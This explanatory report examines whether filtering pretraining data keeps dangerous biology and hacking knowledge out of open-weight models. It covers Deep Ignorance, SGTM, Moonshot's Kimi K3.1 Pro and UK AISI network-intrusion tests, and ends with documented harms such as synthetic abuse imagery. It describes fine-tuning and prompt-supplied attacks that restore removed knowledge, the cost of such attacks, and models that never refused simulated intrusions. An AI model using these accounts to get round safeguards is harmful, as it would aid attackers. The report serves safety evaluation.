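The paper's "strong filter" uses only the keyword list and removes every document it flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. The weak filter is just as strict during pretraining but applies both stages to the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%. Even with both stages used throughout, filtering took only 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

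The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers accepted this because they would rather lose harmless biology documents than let dangerous ones through.

The table shows how the models scored before any tampering. Random guessing would score 25% in the first two columns of results.

| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, no options shown | General knowledge and reasoning |
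|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering substantially reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous biology, with little or no loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers on the subject, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of it but still scored well below the unfiltered one. The researchers report that other safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

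The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model false information about the subject, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the model's score. They suspect the false documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### What the test questions measure

The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark written by specialists. It covers facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous biology, so it serves as a proxy for knowledge that researchers would not want to publish. A high score shows that a model remembers such facts, but not that it could plan a project, work out why an experiment failed or guide a novice through laboratory work.

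Many of the questions are also easy to guess. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%. Three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly after seeing only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 for the multiple-choice results above. They also made a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

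To check that the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, the researchers trained both a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 practice documents. Both models' scores rose by about two percentage points, so the gap between them reflects a difference in knowledge.

However, the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. It scored 43.0% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 64.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. The weak filter halved the model's margin over random guessing, from 18 points to 9. The experiment can't show whether filtering would remove as large a share of the knowledge from a model that would otherwise score well.

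### Nine hours on one chip

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens are "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. A rough calculation shows how little computing they require. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The attack therefore took about

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

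A modern data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in roughly nine hours. By the same formula, pretraining on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, about 1,800 times as many. By the paper's own measurements, pretraining one model took 15,632 chip-hours, which is close to what these figures imply. The chips used ran faster than assumed here, but the method of saving memory required extra operations.

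Nine hours on one chip is no obstacle for a well-funded attacker, who could repeat the attack a hundred times with different settings and still use only about 6% of the computing that pretraining took. Larger models take more computing to attack, but even for one with a hundred times as many parameters, a single attempt with the same amount of training would take about 900 chip-hours. The experiment ended before the filtered models caught up, so it doesn't show how much more training they would have needed.

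That leaves the problem of finding good training material, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the main barrier. A state or a wealthy group could hire specialists to assemble it, so filtering is likely to work best against people who can rent a chip but have no access to experts.

The result may also depend on how the attacker trains the model. *DETER* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress a subject during pretraining, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning settings can substantially reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. Its researchers therefore adjusted the training speed in the attacker's favour when measuring how much fine-tuning a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues used one speed throughout. Their study shows that one kind of attack failed with 305 million tokens, but a better attack might succeed with fewer.

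### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker can also give a filtered model the information it lacks. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy with the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summaries.

The researchers then added Circuit Breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen subject comes up. Filtered models with this protection resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit Breaking alone quickly stopped working after harmless fine-tuning, but filtering did not. The two methods therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses, though none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

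This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had already found the right paper for each question. Someone planning real harm would have to know what to look for, judge which sources to trust and combine information from many of them. A model that can answer a question about a summary may not be able to do all of this. But the models in this experiment were small and had not been trained as assistants, and a more capable model would probably make much better use of a library or a search tool.

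### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results

Anthropic published its own filtering study in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained matching models with and without it. Filtering lowered the score on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

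(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

They found no significant loss in the other abilities they tested, including chemistry, biology and programming. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their study is evidence that filtering can reduce a model's dangerous knowledge, but not that the reduction lasts under fine-tuning.

The study also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. The researchers compared several classifiers on documents written by an AI model, and the most accurate one used a large language model. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect the filter failed because the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Developers therefore can't be sure a filter works until they have trained a model on the filtered data.

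For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters and cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues report that this filtering was ineffective. They conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how the developer does it.

One possible explanation is that a model can still learn a good deal of biology from half a biology dataset. Another is that a model as large as gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, can learn a subject from the little that a filter misses. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI hasn't said how much text it removed. Casper and colleagues note that developers often leave this out of their documentation.

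Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. As a result, the most detailed public evidence comes from models much smaller than the models that cause the most concern.

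### Whole fields, narrow topics and attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works less well for attitudes, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, than for scientific facts. To test this, they compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by another group, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Without any attack, the filtered model complied with none of the harmful requests, while the unfiltered one scored 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale of compliance. After fine-tuning with either of two methods, both models scored about the same, between 0.54 and 0.57. When the prompt included examples of harmful answers, the filtered model complied more than the unfiltered one, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.67.

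Rudeness and compliance are styles of writing that use ordinary words, unlike a fact that appears in only a few documents. A model trained only on polite text still learns how to insult someone, because that text contains all the necessary words and many arguments. A few examples are then enough to bring out the behaviour.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, the model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. They had worried that a model that knew no medicine would be unable to recognise medical questions and refuse them. They think it succeeded because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is different, because the model would have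 to notice that familiar words were being used in a hostile way.

Removing individual tokens also took away more medical knowledge than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. A model trained with whole documents removed predicted it as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than usual on biology, but showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

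Scientific knowledge, however, isn't always easy to filter. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering gives durable protection only if it removes a whole field of science or engineering rather than a niche topic. This is probably because a model trained on the surrounding field needs only a little extra text to learn the missing topic. A broader filter therefore protects better, but it also makes the model less useful to doctors, biologists and other legitimate users.

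### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering fails when the classifier doesn't recognise a dangerous document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to avoid this problem. The model learns the dangerous subject in a small, separate part of its weights, which the developer deletes before release. SGTM handles each document according to how confidently the classifier labels it.

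| Training document | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Clearly about the dangerous subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Clearly about something else | The reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them |
| Uncertain | All the weights can change |

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Dangerous documents that nobody labelled do less damage than they would under filtering, because the reserved weights already specialise in the subject and most of the learning from those documents tends to happen there.

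The researchers first tested this on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one test, their program failed to label a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

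They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general knowledge, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model. Filtered models needed 85 million to 92 million, and a model treated with a leading unlearning method needed only 13 million. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, or 3.7% of the total, so the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject.

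SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as strict filtering did, but needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a model trained this way could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They also acknowledge that their models were far too small to test directly for dangerous abilities.

Another advantage of the method is that one training run produces two versions of the model. A developer could publish the version without the reserved weights and offer the complete one to approved researchers through a monitored service. This would reduce the loss to legitimate specialists, as long as the developer kept the complete version secure.

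### O'Brien's change of mind

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, one of *Deep Ignorance*'s two lead authors, wrote on the discussion site LessWrong that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety", because attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing subject or supply the information while it runs (O'Brien, 2026). He was worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and that his paper might have painted "a too rosy picture". The paper had reported both weaknesses, but he now thinks it should have emphasized them more.

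His main reason is that AI models have become more useful to people who already have the information they need. When he wrote the paper in 2025, he argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because an attacker could use the search tool directly. He now thinks he failed to look beyond the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an agent that can read papers, make plans and keep working for days might help an attacker who could have found the papers alone.

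O'Brien wants developers to find ways to stop an open-weight model from learning a dangerous subject later or reasoning about it when someone supplies the facts. He expects this to require new science because he doesn't think scaling up existing methods will be enough.

In reply, one person asked which companies were treating filtering as robust, having seen little about it from open-weight developers. Another argued that companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor models, so the danger of false reassurance is small. O'Brien disagreed and cited Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a capable model that had made headlines for having hacking data filtered out. A third person had become more optimistic about filtering.

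A contributor also quoted the British MP Sarah Edwards, who had asked at a parliamentary hearing why models need to learn about "everything in the world". A model that helps a council answer letters doesn't need to know virology, so its developer could filter its training data very broadly without making it much less useful. That is a good argument for specialised models, but it is less helpful to developers of general-purpose models, who want them to be good at as many subjects as possible.

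O'Brien's change of mind is about how much protection filtering gives against someone with a capable AI agent and access to scientific papers, not about the paper's measurements. The filtered models still knew less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered one, and they resisted fine-tuning for much longer than models with the other safeguards in the comparison.

### Reconstructing what was removed

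A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge. When O'Brien announced the paper in 2025, one reader objected that a model could deduce how a bomb functions from general physics and chemistry, even if it had never read about bombs. News stories, fiction and ordinary textbooks might also contain what the reader called "shadows" of the removed knowledge. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove basic science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful.

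The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention. That was more reassuring in 2025 than it is now that agents can do much of a researcher's work. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. They consider it an open question whether models could develop dangerous abilities from text that has passed a filter.

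Filtering may become either more or less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. But they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from a few documents that slip through. Shilov and colleagues point to research on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford add that developers may struggle to build them. Their own filter relied on labels from AI models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer of the world's most capable model would have no better model to do the labelling.

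A model can probably reconstruct filtered knowledge more easily in some subjects than in others. It may be able to derive a principle of engineering, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment that depends on the details of a particular organism. Someone has to do the experiment or find a report of it. In programming, a model can test its guesses by running code. Biology may therefore be one of the better subjects for filtering, and a method that works there may not work in other subjects.

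Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if models could reconstruct some of the filtered knowledge. A model that has to work out a dangerous procedure step by step gives a monitoring system more to detect than one that has memorized it. This benefits a closed-weight service, but nobody monitors a copy of an open-weight model running on a private machine.

### An experiment at frontier scale

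Casper and colleagues say the research most relevant to actual risk would test how realistic changes to training data affect the most capable models. To settle the main disagreements, a developer would need to train at least two such models the same way, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. Smaller pairs trained by the same method would show whether filtering works better or worse as models get larger.

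Independent testers would then try to bring the filtered model up to the level of the unfiltered one. They would need to

- fine-tune it with increasing amounts of text from several sources, searching for the most effective settings each time.
- give it documents and search tools, both before and after fine-tuning.
- ask it to work out missing knowledge from general science, without any of the removed text.
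- set it long, realistic tasks as well as exam questions, and compare how much it helps novices and experts.
- measure how much the filter costs doctors, biologists and other legitimate users.

The most important result would be how much text, expert time and computing is needed to close the gap. Some tests would involve dangerous information, so the testers would have to work in secure conditions and might be able to publish only a summary.

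The experiment would require training two models at least as large as gpt-oss-120b, which took more than 130 times as many chip-hours to train as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Few organisations other than the leading developers could afford this. A developer already planning to train one such model would have to pay only for the second, but it would also have to publish details that companies usually keep secret.

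Developers would have good grounds for counting filtering in favour of release if the filtered model stayed well behind an unfiltered one on realistic tasks, even with search tools and the best fine-tuning a serious attacker could afford. But if a collection of papers and a few days of fine-tuning were enough for it to catch up, they would have to assess the model as if they had never filtered its data.

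## What happened when Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model O'Brien cited, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its download page, about 400 times as many as each *Deep Ignorance* model. Moonshot removed data about hacking, not biology, and published scores for versions of the model with and without the filter. The scores give some idea of how data filtering affects a large commercial model, although Moonshot filtered much less thoroughly than O'Brien and colleagues did.

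### Kimi K3 in July 2026

K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as an open-weight model by 27 July. Before that date, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into a simulated company network or write exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a system).

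K3 was more willing to hack than able to. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading US models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never completed the most serious kind of attack, but the benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the route in one of ten attempts. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the route in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting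 off alarms, and a route its designers had planted. The institutes had also switched off the US models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may have been weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on the output of Anthropic's models, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so that output would contain little about hacking. If so, K3 had already been through a kind of accidental data filtering. But K3 was also poor at long programming tasks in general, which could explain its low hacking scores just as well. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3 scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line tasks.

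### Which data Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro in late October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program makes successful behaviour more likely. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the announcement's security section. As Moonshot scaled up the later training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting flaws. The company traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the mid-training text, which the model sees soon after pretraining. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general programming tasks. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but this seems generous to Moonshot because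 the training included security tasks.

Moonshot did this filtering late in the model's development. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start.

Moonshot also had the limited aim of not letting its open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. This standard lets a developer publish a model that is very good at hacking, as long as some other model is better. Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro met the standard because it trailed closed-weight models that had been public for at least three months. The company may also have had regulators in mind. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find vulnerabilities.

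### A difference of two tasks

Moonshot measured the filter's effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program inside a sealed environment. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, adds that the test had no strict time limit and no cap on the length of the model's output.

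The percentages below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column shows how many tasks each percentage would represent in a test of 21.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
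| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably contains 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it contains 21, the filtered build solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one, which could easily be luck. When two equally good builds differ on two tasks, both differences will favour the unfiltered build a quarter of the time.

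Even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the progress since K3. The filtered build failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3. In this test, the model starts with a hint about a flaw that someone else has already found, so the unfiltered score does not justify 字母榜's inference that the model could get through almost any security measure with enough time.

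Outside measurements confirm that the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Franzen reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found the model's score rose from 58% to 95% on one security benchmark, and from 41% to 64% on the firm's broader Cyber Index. A version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored lower on the Cyber Index, at 57%, although Moonshot's own test had put DeepSeek's model ahead. These figures don't show how much the filter reduced the released model's hacking ability, because they include no unfiltered build.

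Maier's account mentions no test of whether fine-tuning could restore the missing skill. Moonshot's figures therefore measure what the model could do at release, but not its tamper resistance.

### Trying again

An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again, and this can make up for a lower success rate. Suppose that an attacker gives the model the same three attempts that Moonshot did, and then, if they all fail, gives it three more. If the two rounds were independent, meaning that failure in one did not make failure in the other any more likely, the filtered model would fail both with probability

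0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 0.036.

It would therefore succeed 96.4% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered model in a single round. If the individual attempts were also independent, the attacker would need only four or five attempts with the filtered model to match three with the unfiltered one.

Real attempts aren't independent, because every attempt uses the same weights. A model that fails because it lacks the understanding a task requires will probably fail again. In the extreme case, the filtered model solves 81% of the tasks every time and can never solve the others, so a second round adds nothing. The true figure for two rounds is between 81% and 96.4%. A filter that makes some tasks impossible for a model is more useful than one that makes success less likely on each attempt, even if both produce the same score. We can't tell from Moonshot's percentages which kind of filter it built.

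Outside a test, attempts also affect each other. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, who can then fix the vulnerability, or it may teach the attacker something useful for the next one. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can move on to another whose defenders haven't been alerted.

### Why hacking skill is hard to filter out

A programmer fixing a crash reads unfamiliar code, works out which input causes the fault, and runs the program repeatedly to see what goes wrong. Someone writing an exploit does the same, then takes some specialised steps to turn the crash into control of the machine. A developer can remove documents about those last steps, but removing documents that teach the shared skills would ruin the model as a programming assistant, which is a large part of what customers want it for.

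字母榜 reports that Moonshot attributed the remaining hacking ability to general programming and long debugging sessions. The outside tests fit this explanation. K3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67% while its hacking scores also rose, as one would expect if the skills overlap. But both improvements followed the same additional training, so this doesn't prove that one skill produced the other.

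Dangerous biology depends more than hacking does on particular facts that a model can't deduce. A hacking task often comes with much of the necessary information, because the attacker can examine the software itself. In Moonshot's test, the filtered model had the source code, which put it in much the same position as the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models when they had a summary of the right paper.

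A model can test its guesses by running code, so it can work out some of what the filter removed. Reinforcement learning uses the same quick feedback, which may be why exercises unrelated to security can make a model better at hacking.

Defenders also need hacking skills, and often write an exploit to prove that a flaw needs urgent fixing. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to help organisations check neglected software, and removing enough hacking data to make the model useless to intruders would probably have made it bad at that too.

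Filtering may still work better for some parts of hacking than others. For instance, hiding malicious software from antivirus programs has less in common with everyday programming than debugging does. Moonshot's single overall score doesn't show whether the filter had more effect on such specialised knowledge.

### The UK institute's test in December

Moonshot published the weights in November. On 8 December, the UK's AISI released its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is a closed-weight model that Anthropic released in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had considered an earlier version, Mythos Preview, so dangerous that it began a programme costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the US government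 had also ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos.

AISI gave Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 the same software tools, no internet access, and three new simulated networks to attack. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested K3.1 Pro as released, through an online service. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

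| Network | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections | Completed 3 of 10 attempts, reaching step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no passwords and one vulnerable website to target; the machines have security updates and the accounts have fewer privileges | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, reaching step 21 of 23 at best |
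| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route and no known way in | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, these results support AISI's word "comparable" but don't show that K3.1 Pro is better. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most twice in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to modify it or trick it into helping. K3's safeguards had been just as ineffective in July. Someone with the weights could have removed trained refusals, but refusals might still have deterred people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, although an attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts.

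Moonshot can still say that it kept to its stated aim. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed-weight OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, broke into the hardest network in every completed run. K3.1 Pro was therefore well short of the most capable models. But AISI also describes it as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on these networks, so its release raised the level of hacking ability that anyone can download. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, a typical lag for open-weight models.

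The test had much the same limitations as the one in July. Nobody was defending the networks, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route. None of the networks used cloud services, which many real companies depend on. AISI also didn't test exploit development, the skill Moonshot measured, so its results can't be used to check Moonshot's figures.

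### The missing comparison

Moonshot's filter was mild. The company removed some data at two late stages of training, but it did not change K3's pretraining and kept the programming exercises that probably supplied much of the hacking ability. The resulting model could still break into a simulated company network without human help. A developer therefore could not rely on a filter like this one to make a dangerous model safe to release.

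The case is much weaker evidence about hardening in general. It doesn't show what would have happened if Moonshot had filtered the data from the start of pretraining, or had accepted a worse programming assistant in exchange for a stronger filter. It also doesn't test methods for making refusals durable, because K3.1 Pro had no refusals that affected these tasks. And a disappointing result for hacking doesn't imply an equally disappointing one for biology, which overlaps less with the skills customers want.

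AISI's results cover only the filtered model, so they don't show whether the filter had any effect on its networks. If the unfiltered build also completed Doing Life in about three of ten attempts, the filter made no visible difference to this kind of attack. If the unfiltered build succeeded in eight, the filter was much more useful than Moonshot's own test suggests.

Small differences at each step can compound into a large difference over a long attack. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of getting through each of the 23 steps, and that one failure ends the attempt. With a 95% chance at each step, it would complete the attack 31% of the time (0.95²³ ≈ 0.31). With a 97% chance, it would succeed 50% of the time. A filter that made each step only slightly harder could therefore prevent many complete attacks, although the benefit would be smaller against an attacker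 who can keep trying.

Ten attempts would be too few to detect such an effect. AISI would need about 90 attempts with each build to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence. If failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the comparison would cost around $8,000. Recording how far each attempt got, as AISI already does, would provide more information for the same money.

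Moonshot published weights only for the filtered build, so testers would need the company to give them access to the unfiltered one. They could then fine-tune the filtered build on security material and measure how much training it needs to match the unfiltered build. This would be the first evidence of how long the filter's effect lasts.

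## How much harm modified open-weight models add

AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro measured what a downloaded model could do to a simulated network, not whether anyone had used one against a real target. The tests are evidence of laboratory capability, which is different from evidence that people can easily get a model (availability) or that someone used one and hurt somebody (documented harm). A capable, popular model can cause little harm, and a great deal of harm can come from a model that would do badly in any test of hacking or biology.

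Some of the documented harm would have happened without modified open-weight models, because some offenders would have succeeded with other tools. The evidence is much stronger for some threats than for others.

### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

The best-documented harm is child sexual abuse material made with altered image and video models. In *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, call open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders. Offenders can run these models on their own machines, where no request is refused or reported. The analysts have seen offenders warn each other against cloud services because a company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

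This is unusually direct evidence that open weights add harm. The offenders had closed-weight alternatives and explained that they rejected them because they wanted the privacy that only a downloaded model gives. They also share their modifications. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of identified victims, so survivors can appear in new images years after the abuse ended.

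The charity's counts are harder to interpret. The table combines annual figures from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with newer ones from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 2024 figure for still images is inferred from the charity's two-year total.

| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
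| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | About 4,500 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the new figures |

Analysts found about a third fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024, while videos went from almost none to thousands. In the first half of 2026, they found 40% more still images than in all of 2025, but slightly fewer than in all of 2024. The rise in still images can therefore look like a surge or a recovery, depending on whether the comparison starts in 2025 or 2024.

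The rise in videos is more informative. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, developers released several open-source video models in 2025, and offenders started using them immediately. Its analysts believe that some people switched from making images to making videos, although the charity doesn't record this. It cautions that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The timing fits the view that new open-weight models made a new kind of abuse practical, but the charity's counts don't show what share of the videos came from those models.

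The true total is certainly higher than any of these counts, because offenders keep models on offline devices and exchange files over encrypted networks. Victims' reports are another partial measure. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports that included sexual images of themselves they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Some of those images may have come from commercial "nudifying" apps or ordinary photo editing.

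Hardening could only partly reduce this threat. A developer that kept sexual images out of an image model's training data would make the model less useful to offenders, but many offenders already have abuse images and fine-tune models on them. In the UK, it is illegal to adapt or distribute a model to make such images, and developing one can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

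### Hacking and fraud

Criminals also use altered language models, though the harm is much less clear. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes earlier research on 212 cases involving services that sell AI assistance to criminals. The researchers who studied these cases identified eight language models behind the services and found that some sellers used models without safeguards. The services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and produced attack code. This is evidence of use, but it doesn't establish how many people lost money or how many would have lost it anyway to fraudsters using other tools.

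The evidence on more serious attacks comes from laboratory tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's CAISI also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly.

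Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the web host Donweb's blog, the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed this out and thinks it weakens the case for banning open-weight models. This is a fair challenge to predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time for someone to plan an attack and for others to discover it, investigate it and publish their findings.

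Tracing an attack to a particular model is also difficult. Investigators can recover the commands an intruder ran and the files left behind, but these rarely identify the model that wrote them. A company that offers a closed-weight model as a service may have a record of the attacker's conversation, but if the attacker runs a model on their own machine, the only record may be on that machine. Even if investigators seize the machine, they still have to work out whether the attack would have gone differently without the model.

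People would notice a wave of attacks on hospitals or power grids whatever its cause, so the lack of one is good evidence that GLM-5.3 had not produced one by early October. The absence of traced attacks is much weaker evidence that ordinary crime has not become a little cheaper to commit. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. If so, the added harm would be more break-ins of a familiar kind, which investigators looking for distinctive AI attacks would miss.

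### Extremism and biological weapons

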